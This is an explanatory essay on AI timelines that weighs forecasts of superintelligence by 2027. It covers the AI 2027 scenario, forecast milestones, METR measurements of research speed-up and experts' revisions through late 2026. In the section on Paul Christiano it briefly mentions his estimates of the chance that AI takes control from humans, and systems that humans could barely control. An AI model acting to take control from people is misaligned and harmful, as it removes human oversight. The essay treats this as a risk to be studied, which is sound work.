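# Is superintelligence by 2027 a reasonable forecast, and what does it imply about risk?

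## What "superintelligence by 2027" claims

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would be much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The looser term artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. People have been predicting when such AI will arrive for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, collected these predictions in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and thought they had held up fairly well.

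The year 2027 became associated with superintelligence in the spring of 2025. In March, the AI company Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a fictional company whose AI systems become superintelligent before the end of 2027. As of early December 2026, some forecasters expect roughly this to happen, others give it less than a 50% chance, and others dismiss it. When such a system might arrive is a separate question from how dangerous it would be and what governments should do about it. Even when discussing the date, people often misunderstand each other because they use "superintelligence", "by 2027" and "reasonable" in different senses.

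### The milestones

AGI is awkward to forecast because the date depends heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the median date for AGI was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another. The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term with a series of narrower milestones, and much of the argument over 2027 now uses its vocabulary.

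The lowest milestone is the automated coder (AC). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Engineers may still have useful work to do at that point. The definition only compares losing them with losing AI, and a company could meet it while keeping every engineer it has, since engineers and AI together may still do better than AI alone. The 2025 scenario used a stricter milestone, the superhuman coder. To meet it, according to *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a company must be able to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder.

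AI research involves writing code, but also deciding which experiments are worth running and working out what the results mean, a skill these forecasters call research taste. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do both. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely wholly on automated researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. The 2025 definition required the ability of the best human researcher at thirty times the speed and in thirty times the numbers, so SAR forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are not quite forecasts of the same thing.

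The AC and the SAR both concern one industry's research, but a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is general. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. Where the AI Futures Project still writes "AGI" on a chart, it means TED-AI.

ASI stands above that. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the gap between an ASI and the best humans at twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the gap as a ratio in the parallel case of AI researchers. If it is also a ratio here, then in a field where the best person is worth four median professionals, an ASI would be worth sixteen of the best. This seems hard to measure in most professions. Still, under this definition, beating most humans at most things isn't enough to make a system superintelligent.

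Some people expect the later milestones to follow the earlier ones within a year or so because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a version in which better architectures, training methods and data make systems dramatically more capable on the chips that companies already own. Takeoff is the period between AI that automates AI research and superintelligence, though some writers count from an earlier point, the full automation of coding.

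Forecasters disagree widely about how long takeoff would last. Simulations with the AI Futures Project's model ranged from a takeoff of months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power arrives. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of getting from an automated coder to ASI at 30% in under a year and 60% in under three. On those numbers, even if an automated coder were certain to appear on January 1, 2027, the chance of ASI by the end of that year would be about 30%.

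People who cite 2027 mean different levels of AI capability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's "powerful AI". Anthropic defined that term separately from these levels, partly by comparison with Nobel Prize winners.

| Who | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025, as Redwood Research quote it | AI with the intellectual capabilities of Nobel Prize winners, or better, across most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
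| The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025, in its "race" ending | Superhuman coder, then ASI | March 2027, then December 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Of these, only the scenario puts ASI in 2027. The November 2026 post's subtitle states that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all, but the milestone the post describes as likely is the SAR. ASI is at least two milestones further on, so reading the post as a forecast of "superintelligence in 2027" overstates its claim.

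American officials have given the word an unrelated meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, applies the new term to whatever federal law already calls AI, including machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition probably covers spam filters, which would mean the forecast came true long ago. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, so the official meaning may change.

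### Two deadlines a year apart

"By 2027" can mean before 1 January 2027, which is now weeks away, or before the end of 2027, which leaves more than a year. Anthropic's forecast window includes dates on both sides of 1 January 2027, so a system that met its description in February 2027 would fulfil the forecast but miss the stricter deadline. Lifland and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "before 2028". From here on, "by 2027" means before the end of 2027 unless a sentence gives another date.

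### Mode, median and running total

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated milestone will be reached. Here is an invented example that someone might have made at the start of 2025.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 12% | 15% |
| 2027 | 20% | 35% |
| 2028 | 14% | 49% |
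| 2029 | 10% | 59% |
| Later | 41% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely year, 2027. The cumulative probability is the running total in the last column, which is 35% at the end of 2027. On the stricter reading of "by 2027", it is 15%. The median is the date when the running total reaches 50%, early in 2029.

So the same person can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year for superintelligence, that it will probably not arrive by 2027, and that their median is 2029. The most likely year and the median differ because the distribution has a long tail. The later years have a combined probability of 41%, although no single one of them need be anywhere near 20%.

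If 2025 and 2026 pass without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the usual rule is to spread the 15% assigned to those two years proportionally over the remaining years, by dividing each year's probability by 0.85. The chance of arrival during 2027 rises from 20% to about 24%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 falls from 35% to about 24%, and the median moves from early 2029 to late 2029. A reporter could accurately write either that the forecaster's timelines had lengthened or that arrival in the coming year now looked more likely than before.

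The real forecasts behind the scenario had a similar shape. In a November 2025 note, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year when the scenario was published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

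The same post criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with a newer but different statistic, the date the group's model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs. Forecasts made at different times are comparable only if they use the same statistic for the same milestone.

### Stories and conditions

A scenario is one concrete story about the future, whereas a forecast spreads probability over many. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their scenario as "one of many possible futures", and they wrote two endings, a race and a slowdown, which cannot both happen. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones are useful for thinking a situation through even when any particular detail is unlikely.

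Twenty independent details that are each 90% likely have only a 12% chance of all being right (0.9^20). A detailed scenario can therefore be its writers' best single guess even if they expect it to turn out wrong. The writers did say that their goal was predictive accuracy, though, so it is understandable that readers take the year in the title as a prediction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is conditional on a superhuman coder existing in March 2027 and on nobody increasing the computing power used for training. Under those conditions, their median date was July 2027 for the SAR and April 2028 for ASI, with an 80% interval for ASI from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In the scenario, which they co-wrote, ASI arrives in December 2027. So even if the superhuman coder arrived on the scenario's date, they thought ASI was less than 50% likely to arrive by the end of that year.

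Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires multiplying it by the chance that its condition is met. Suppose, with invented figures, that the superhuman coder has a 20% chance of existing by March 2027, and that if it does, ASI has a 40% chance of following by December. This route contributes 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%, to the chance of ASI by 2027. Quoting the 40% alone leaves out the 80% chance that the coder doesn't exist by March. Other routes, such as a coder that arrives in May followed by a faster takeoff, would add to the 8%.

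The condition in the November 2026 update is about human choices. Lifland and colleagues call the SAR likely in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they argue urgently for a slowdown. (Presumably the condition also covers their 35–65% for TED-AI, though the sentence that gives the range does not repeat it.)

Suppose a forecaster puts 60% on a milestone by 2027 if nobody slows down, thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, and expects any slowdown to push the milestone past the end of 2027. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. Without changing their view of the technology, the forecaster thinks the milestone is likely if nobody slows down but less likely than not overall. If a slowdown does happen, missing the milestone wouldn't show that the 60% forecast was wrong, because that forecast assumed no slowdown.

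### What "reasonable" might mean

Calling a forecast reasonable is sometimes a judgement on the forecaster's record. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events they call 30% likely happen. It takes many forecasts to show this, and superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once. How much a single miss counts against a forecaster depends on how sure they were. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, a sceptic who had said 5% will have given that outcome a probability of 95%. A forecaster who had said 35% will have given it 65%, so the outcome favours the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1. Against a forecaster who had said 95%, it favours the sceptic by 19 to 1.

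More often people mean that a forecast is defensible on the present evidence, so that somebody who knows the same facts cannot point to a mistake in it. Two forecasters can meet this standard with quite different dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland build their models together and watch the same data, but in April 2026 their medians for the automated coder were still two years apart, at mid-2028 and mid-2030.

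A forecast can also be reasonable in the sense that it is worth planning for, which depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and a precaution that costs $1 million would prevent a $50 million loss if it arrived. The precaution would save $5 million on average, and it would be worth buying until the probability fell below 2%. If it would prevent a loss of only $5 million, a 10% chance would not justify it. Someone who says superintelligence probably won't arrive by 2027 therefore may not disagree with someone who says governments should prepare for it now.

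## The case that it will arrive in 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He mostly extrapolated from past progress. He argued that language models had gone from roughly a preschooler's ability to a bright high-school student's in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that more computing power and better algorithms would bring another jump of that size by 2027. Automated AI researchers, he argued, would then develop superintelligence.

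In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Kokotajlo and colleagues. A year later he mostly stood by this, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that it could come within a few years or even in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026) that one of Amodei's shorter-range predictions, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, had been wrong. Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic.

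### The argument in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues worked out the idea month by month. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out an unfolding situation, and took comments from more than 100 people. In 2021, Kokotajlo had also written a forecast of the years up to 2026 that correctly anticipated export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in writing before they answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, also lists the forecast's errors. For example, it predicted the chip controls for 2024, but they came in 2022, and it predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

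The argument starts by extrapolating coding ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Horizons have been growing exponentially. Forecasters can use today's horizon and the doubling time to calculate when models will reach the horizon required for an automated coder, an AI that would let a company do without human programmers.

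Suppose the horizon is one hour now and doubles every four months, and the required horizon is 2,000 hours, or one working year. Reaching it takes eleven doublings, or 44 months. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching it takes about 27 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because the sum 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … never exceeds 40. So a small disagreement about the shape of the curve can move the date by well over a year. The blogger titotal made this shape a main target of his critique. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that people disagree strongly about it, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for an automated coder.

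The next step is from automated coding to faster research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast measured this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means that a company with AI makes as much research progress in one week as it would make in five weeks without it. The forecast gave the superhuman coder a multiplier of about 5 and the superhuman AI researcher about 25. The coder's multiplier is much lower than its coding speed, which is thirty times that of the best human across thousands of copies, because researchers also have to run experiments, and these take chips and time however fast the code is written. Researchers also need research taste, which a superhuman coder may lack.

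A commenter on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, defended the scenario as "quite aggressive, but plausible" and restated this step. Once superhuman coders exist, the commenter argued, humans working without AI help would need perhaps five more years to build a superhuman AI researcher. If AI made this work 5 times faster throughout, it would take one year, and at 25 times faster it would take about ten weeks. The multiplier would start near 5 and climb towards 25 as the systems improved. If it climbs at a steady percentage rate per unit of progress, the work takes about six months. The scenario allows five months, from March to August 2027.

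The same process then repeats with a larger multiplier, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the scenario's race ending. Alexander, a co-author, gives a slightly later date in his summary, where AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence "by early 2028".

One objection is that the supply of chips would limit progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply, in Alexander's paraphrase, that better researchers get more out of the same chips. By this account, about half of AI's progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithmic progress went ten times as fast while computing power stayed fixed, overall progress would still be five times as fast as usual. This answers the claim that fixed computing power would stop progress, but it doesn't show that AI could make algorithmic progress ten times as fast, because finding better algorithms also takes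 experiments.

Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 between the project's start in the summer of 2024 and publication. The team kept the scenario centred on 2027 because that was still the year he considered most likely, and partly, Alexander admitted, because changing the scenario would have been annoying.

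### Grading the first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 by calculating how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. A score of 100% means that reality kept pace. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, depending on the kind of average, and they settled on roughly 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator.

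The results varied a lot between measures:

| Measure | The scenario's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company's valuation reaching $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon for coding | A central path from the April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |

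The last row makes the forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was. The forecast's graph, published in April 2025, contained an error, and actual progress was only 0.66 times as fast as its curve showed. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that agents for everyday chores would impress people in demonstrations but struggle to find regular users.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff, which the scenario spread over 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. Without the adjustment for slower growth, that pace gives a range of August 2027 to December 2028. In August they estimated the pace at 70–90%. By this method, superintelligence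 before the end of 2027 requires progress to speed up relative to the scenario.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the average grade of 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, whereas the speed-up that AI was giving to AI research (the "uplift") had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point. Someone from the team behind it replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast, which is some evidence that the systems are useful. But the objection seems right that the uplift matters most, because the argument for 2027 depends on AI accelerating AI research. In early 2026 the uplift was also the measure furthest behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo had themselves reported that it was behind pace. They had lowered their estimate of what the uplift had been in early 2025, so their figure for the end of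 that year was about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's start.

### The revisions

Since April 2025 the AI Futures Project has moved its dates later once and earlier three times.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 | Extrapolated coding ability, then faster AI research |
| Late 2025 | Automated coder | Medians: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | A new model, and progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
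| April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and an impressive new model from Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Two further methods, using coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the authors: likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
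| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |

Like the November forecasts, the August medians are conditional: they assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

Press accounts of the late-2025 revision gave a single date for superintelligence, 2034. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), both following the Guardian, presented it as the new forecast by Kokotajlo and his co-authors. It fits Lifland's numbers much better than Kokotajlo's. Lifland expected an automated coder in early 2032 and a takeoff of about two years, which comes to 2034. Kokotajlo expected the coder in late 2029 and a takeoff of about one year, which comes to late 2030. (Medians don't strictly add up like this, but the error is unlikely to be anything like four years.)

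The April 2026 revision rested largely on METR's chart. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to a new version of METR's data, added newly tested models, and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of February 2026, had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. The total shift was about a year and a half, so about a third of it came from his judgement of one model rather than from the measured trend.

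By August, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had come to think that time horizons were a poor foundation for forecasts. They preferred a method that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier. He also gave weight to other methods, and he and his co-authors expected uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially.

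The result depends heavily on the present uplift, and estimates of it differ widely. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4. If the other two inputs stay the same, the automated coder arrives in September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and in May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The forecasters accept this, but point out that a constant bias would not explain why the surveyed uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

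Their uncertainty was still very wide in August. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would exist by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it still would not exist by October 2070. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would exist by April 2030. The three methods gave similar median dates, which the authors found mildly encouraging.

### What changed in November 2026

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues moved their dates again, this time much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied a less than 4% chance of such a large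 speed-up by November.

This is a multiplier on overall progress, which is much harder to achieve than a 1.7-fold rise in each employee's productivity, because computing power and experiments limit what more productive employees can do. If the estimate is right, the loop at the centre of the argument is already running. Lifland's median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

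Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new estimate into a date for the SAR.

| Method | Date for the SAR | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the uplift that employees report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 | Employees may exaggerate, but an exponential may also be too slow |
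| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | Leaves out any further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The date depends on how much automation existed a year ago |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 | Few runs match |

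The full model gives the earliest date. In most of the runs that survive the filter, AI already had good research taste by September 2026, typically matching a median human researcher. People who work with these systems can judge whether that is true, and if it isn't, February 2027 is too early. The predicted date moved later when the runs also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because a typical run that reaches 1.7 by November does so after faster growth. The paper also cites a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

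Most of the dates fall in 2027, but the methods are not independent. Nearly all of them use either METR's assessment of Anthropic or Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either source could move several dates together. METR also said it would not be surprised if the total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which is no higher than the forecasters' figure for May, and most of the reason for the November revision would disappear. At 3, the situation would be more advanced than the forecasters think. They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and could not reach strong conclusions about why their model had been so far off.

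Kokotajlo's own forecast goes further than the SAR. In late November, Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence itself in 2027. The probability Patel reported for him, more than 50%, was for a less specific prediction, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

### Paul Christiano's view

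Paul Christiano, who is not part of the AI Futures Project, reached a similar view. He heads the Alignment Research Center, co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT usable, and previously led safety work at the US government's AI centre. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026) in which he spoke only for himself, he put the chance of superintelligence in the coming year at "something like maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow. By superintelligence he means systems much better than humans at almost everything, which humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

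One in three is a very high probability for such an event within twelve months. But it is less than half, so Christiano's forecast supports the claim that superintelligence could well arrive by 2027, not that it will. Most of the numbers in his Hinton Lectures the same month, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), are estimates of the chance that AI takes control from humans. He said there that no quantitative model lies behind those estimates and that any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion". His one-in-three forecast seems to be the same kind of judgement.

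*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him at length on what changed his mind, including two developments from the preceding two months. The first was how well AI systems had come to perform on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. The second was reporting from METR and Anthropic, which he read as showing that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled in six to twelve months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power.

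Only the second of these overlaps with the AI Futures Project's evidence. In his second lecture, covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that the advances AI brought to mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He thinks the two fields are alike in many ways. Machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but AI companies are also putting far more money and attention into automating it. The comparison is suggestive, but the messiness may matter a good deal, because a mathematician can often check a proof without running anything, while a machine-learning idea usually has to be tested in an experiment, and large experiments are slow and expensive.

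Christiano used to expect slower progress. In Patel's earlier episode, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Those percentages may refer to a different milestone, so the size of the change is uncertain, but he says his predictions have failed most obviously because things have moved much faster than he anticipated. He also sees no evidence that progress will slow within the next four years.

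### A date that keeps moving

Critics can fairly point out that Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2027 to 2028, then to the end of the decade, and back to 2027 in little more than two years. He may have been responding to the evidence or just to the latest headlines.

Some of the movement in the forecasts comes from comparing a most likely year with medians, and AGI with the automated coder and the SAR. In a comment under *My AI predictions for 2027*, a critic's LessWrong post, someone from the scenario's side replied that everyone who wrote the scenario agreed that timelines were longer than 2027. 2027 is therefore a new date for Lifland.

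Even with consistent definitions, good forecasts change, but they should not change in a predictable direction, because a forecaster who can tell that next year's estimate will be earlier should adopt the earlier estimate now. Kokotajlo and colleagues have moved their dates in both directions, and in April 2026 a commenter on their update could still observe that the dates lay between the original ones and those of late 2025. But their three revisions in 2026 all went in the same direction, as one would expect if they had been reacting too slowly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that they were, because AI companies had been describing their internal pace for months and forecasters should not have needed METR to confirm it. He also asks whether they are too sensitive to the exact points on a graph, which would be the opposite fault.

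The second fault can be measured using a forecaster's probability p for one fixed event, such as an SAR before 2028. The quantity p(1 − p) measures the forecaster's uncertainty, which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. If the forecaster is updating correctly, the squared changes in p should, on average, add up to the fall in uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster goes from 35% to 15%, to 25% and then to 60%. The squared changes add up to about 0.17, but the uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.23 to 0.24. One such sequence proves little, since real surprises happen, but a forecaster whose sequences look like this for many different events is probably reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project keeps dated versions of its full distributions online, so anyone can run this kind of calculation on its forecasts, although a handful of revisions by people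 who work together is a small sample.

The reasons for a revision are better evidence at this stage. Each 2026 update stated what had changed, and the November update also stated how surprising the new information was under the model published in August. If a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event really did happen, the forecasts should change a lot. However, much of the revision depends on one assessment of one company. AI's contribution to research was judged to be behind the scenario in February and five months ahead of it in November. That contribution is also among the hardest quantities in the forecast to measure.

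If 2027 passes without superintelligence, these forecasters should lose some credibility. In *AI #194*, thezvi compares this to the credibility Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, would have deserved to lose for giving Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 if Hillary Clinton had won. An earlier test may come from METR. If it lowers its estimate for Anthropic to about 1.3, forecasters who were responding to the evidence should move their dates most of the way back, as promptly as they brought them forward.

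## The case that 2027 is possible but less likely than not

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same METR report in November 2026 as Lifland and his co-authors but, unlike them, thinks a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably not arrive in 2027. He puts the chance "not so far under 50%". He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but he also worries that some people have overreacted to the report and now treat 2027 as the baseline.

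Mowshowitz and Lifland disagree only slightly. Neither gives an exact figure, but if "likely" means 60% and "not so far under 50%" means 40%, they are twenty points apart on 2027 and perhaps closer on 2028. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

He points to general uncertainty more than to any one obstacle. Past measurements are noisy, nobody knows exactly what full recursive self-improvement requires, and when growth is itself speeding up, a small error in estimating the acceleration moves the forecast date a lot. METR's report changed his mind only slightly, as thezvi explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, because he had already made his large revisions. Others were less prepared, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a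 factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report.

Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" here for anything from an SAR to a TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work. ASI in the stricter sense is more advanced than either, so its chance of arriving by 2027 must be lower than the figure he gives for the SAR.

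### From automated research to superintelligence

How much lower the probability is depends on what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report contains no evidence on that stage. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research at one company, while people with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything.

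The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from the SAR to general superintelligence as one more research milestone. That step could instead require data from other fields, which faster AI research does not automatically supply. An AI company can often score a coding experiment within hours, but a drug trial takes years to produce a result. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck of this kind plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate. His narrower point, which holds whether or not the bottleneck exists, is that METR's work gives people who already expected AI to stall at this step no reason to change their minds.

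Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) estimates the length of a similar gap, from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than one year, 50% less than four, and 75% less than ten. So even if the first kind of AI appeared on 1 January 2027, he would give the second kind only a 25% chance of existing by the end of the year. Alexander co-wrote the 2027 scenario, so he is not a sceptic about fast progress.

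### FutureSearch's partial agreement

The forecasting company FutureSearch held a version of the middle position from the start. It co-wrote the forecast for superhuman coders that accompanied the scenario, and published its disagreements on the day the scenario came out, 3 April 2025. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) gave superhuman coders a significant chance of arriving soon, though smaller than the AI Futures Project did, and expected the developments after that to come much later than in the scenario.

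Schwarz and colleagues expected slower progress mainly because experiments take time, often weeks or months. Researchers, human or artificial, also need to know a lot about their organization and colleagues to make sensible trade-offs. Schwarz and colleagues also doubted that a leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for internal use, because OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue at the time. And they expected slower progress to give governments more time to step in.

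The argument about experiments now looks weaker, since METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed despite the need to run them. It may still hold for later stages, when AI does more of the coding and experiments make up more of the remaining work. The point about governments is untested. Most interruptions to AI development in 2026 came from the companies themselves.

### Ord's broad timelines

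The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the usual debate between short and long timelines is a mistake. In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from earlier in 2026, he argues that almost everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates.

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people have disagreed about this for years. A forecaster who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people with other dates are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. That is hard to justify, since they should be seeing more clearly about half the time. His second reason is that many of these people are themselves very uncertain. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for a TED-AI was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo's most likely presidential term was the next one,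 at 35%, so by his estimate a government that prepared only for that term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts from 339 experts on many AI questions. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the experts agreed on a central estimate for every question, about half of the variation would remain.

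Ord's median forecast is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years away. This implies less than a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, well below Mowshowitz's figure, although Ord wrote before METR's report and was forecasting a different milestone.

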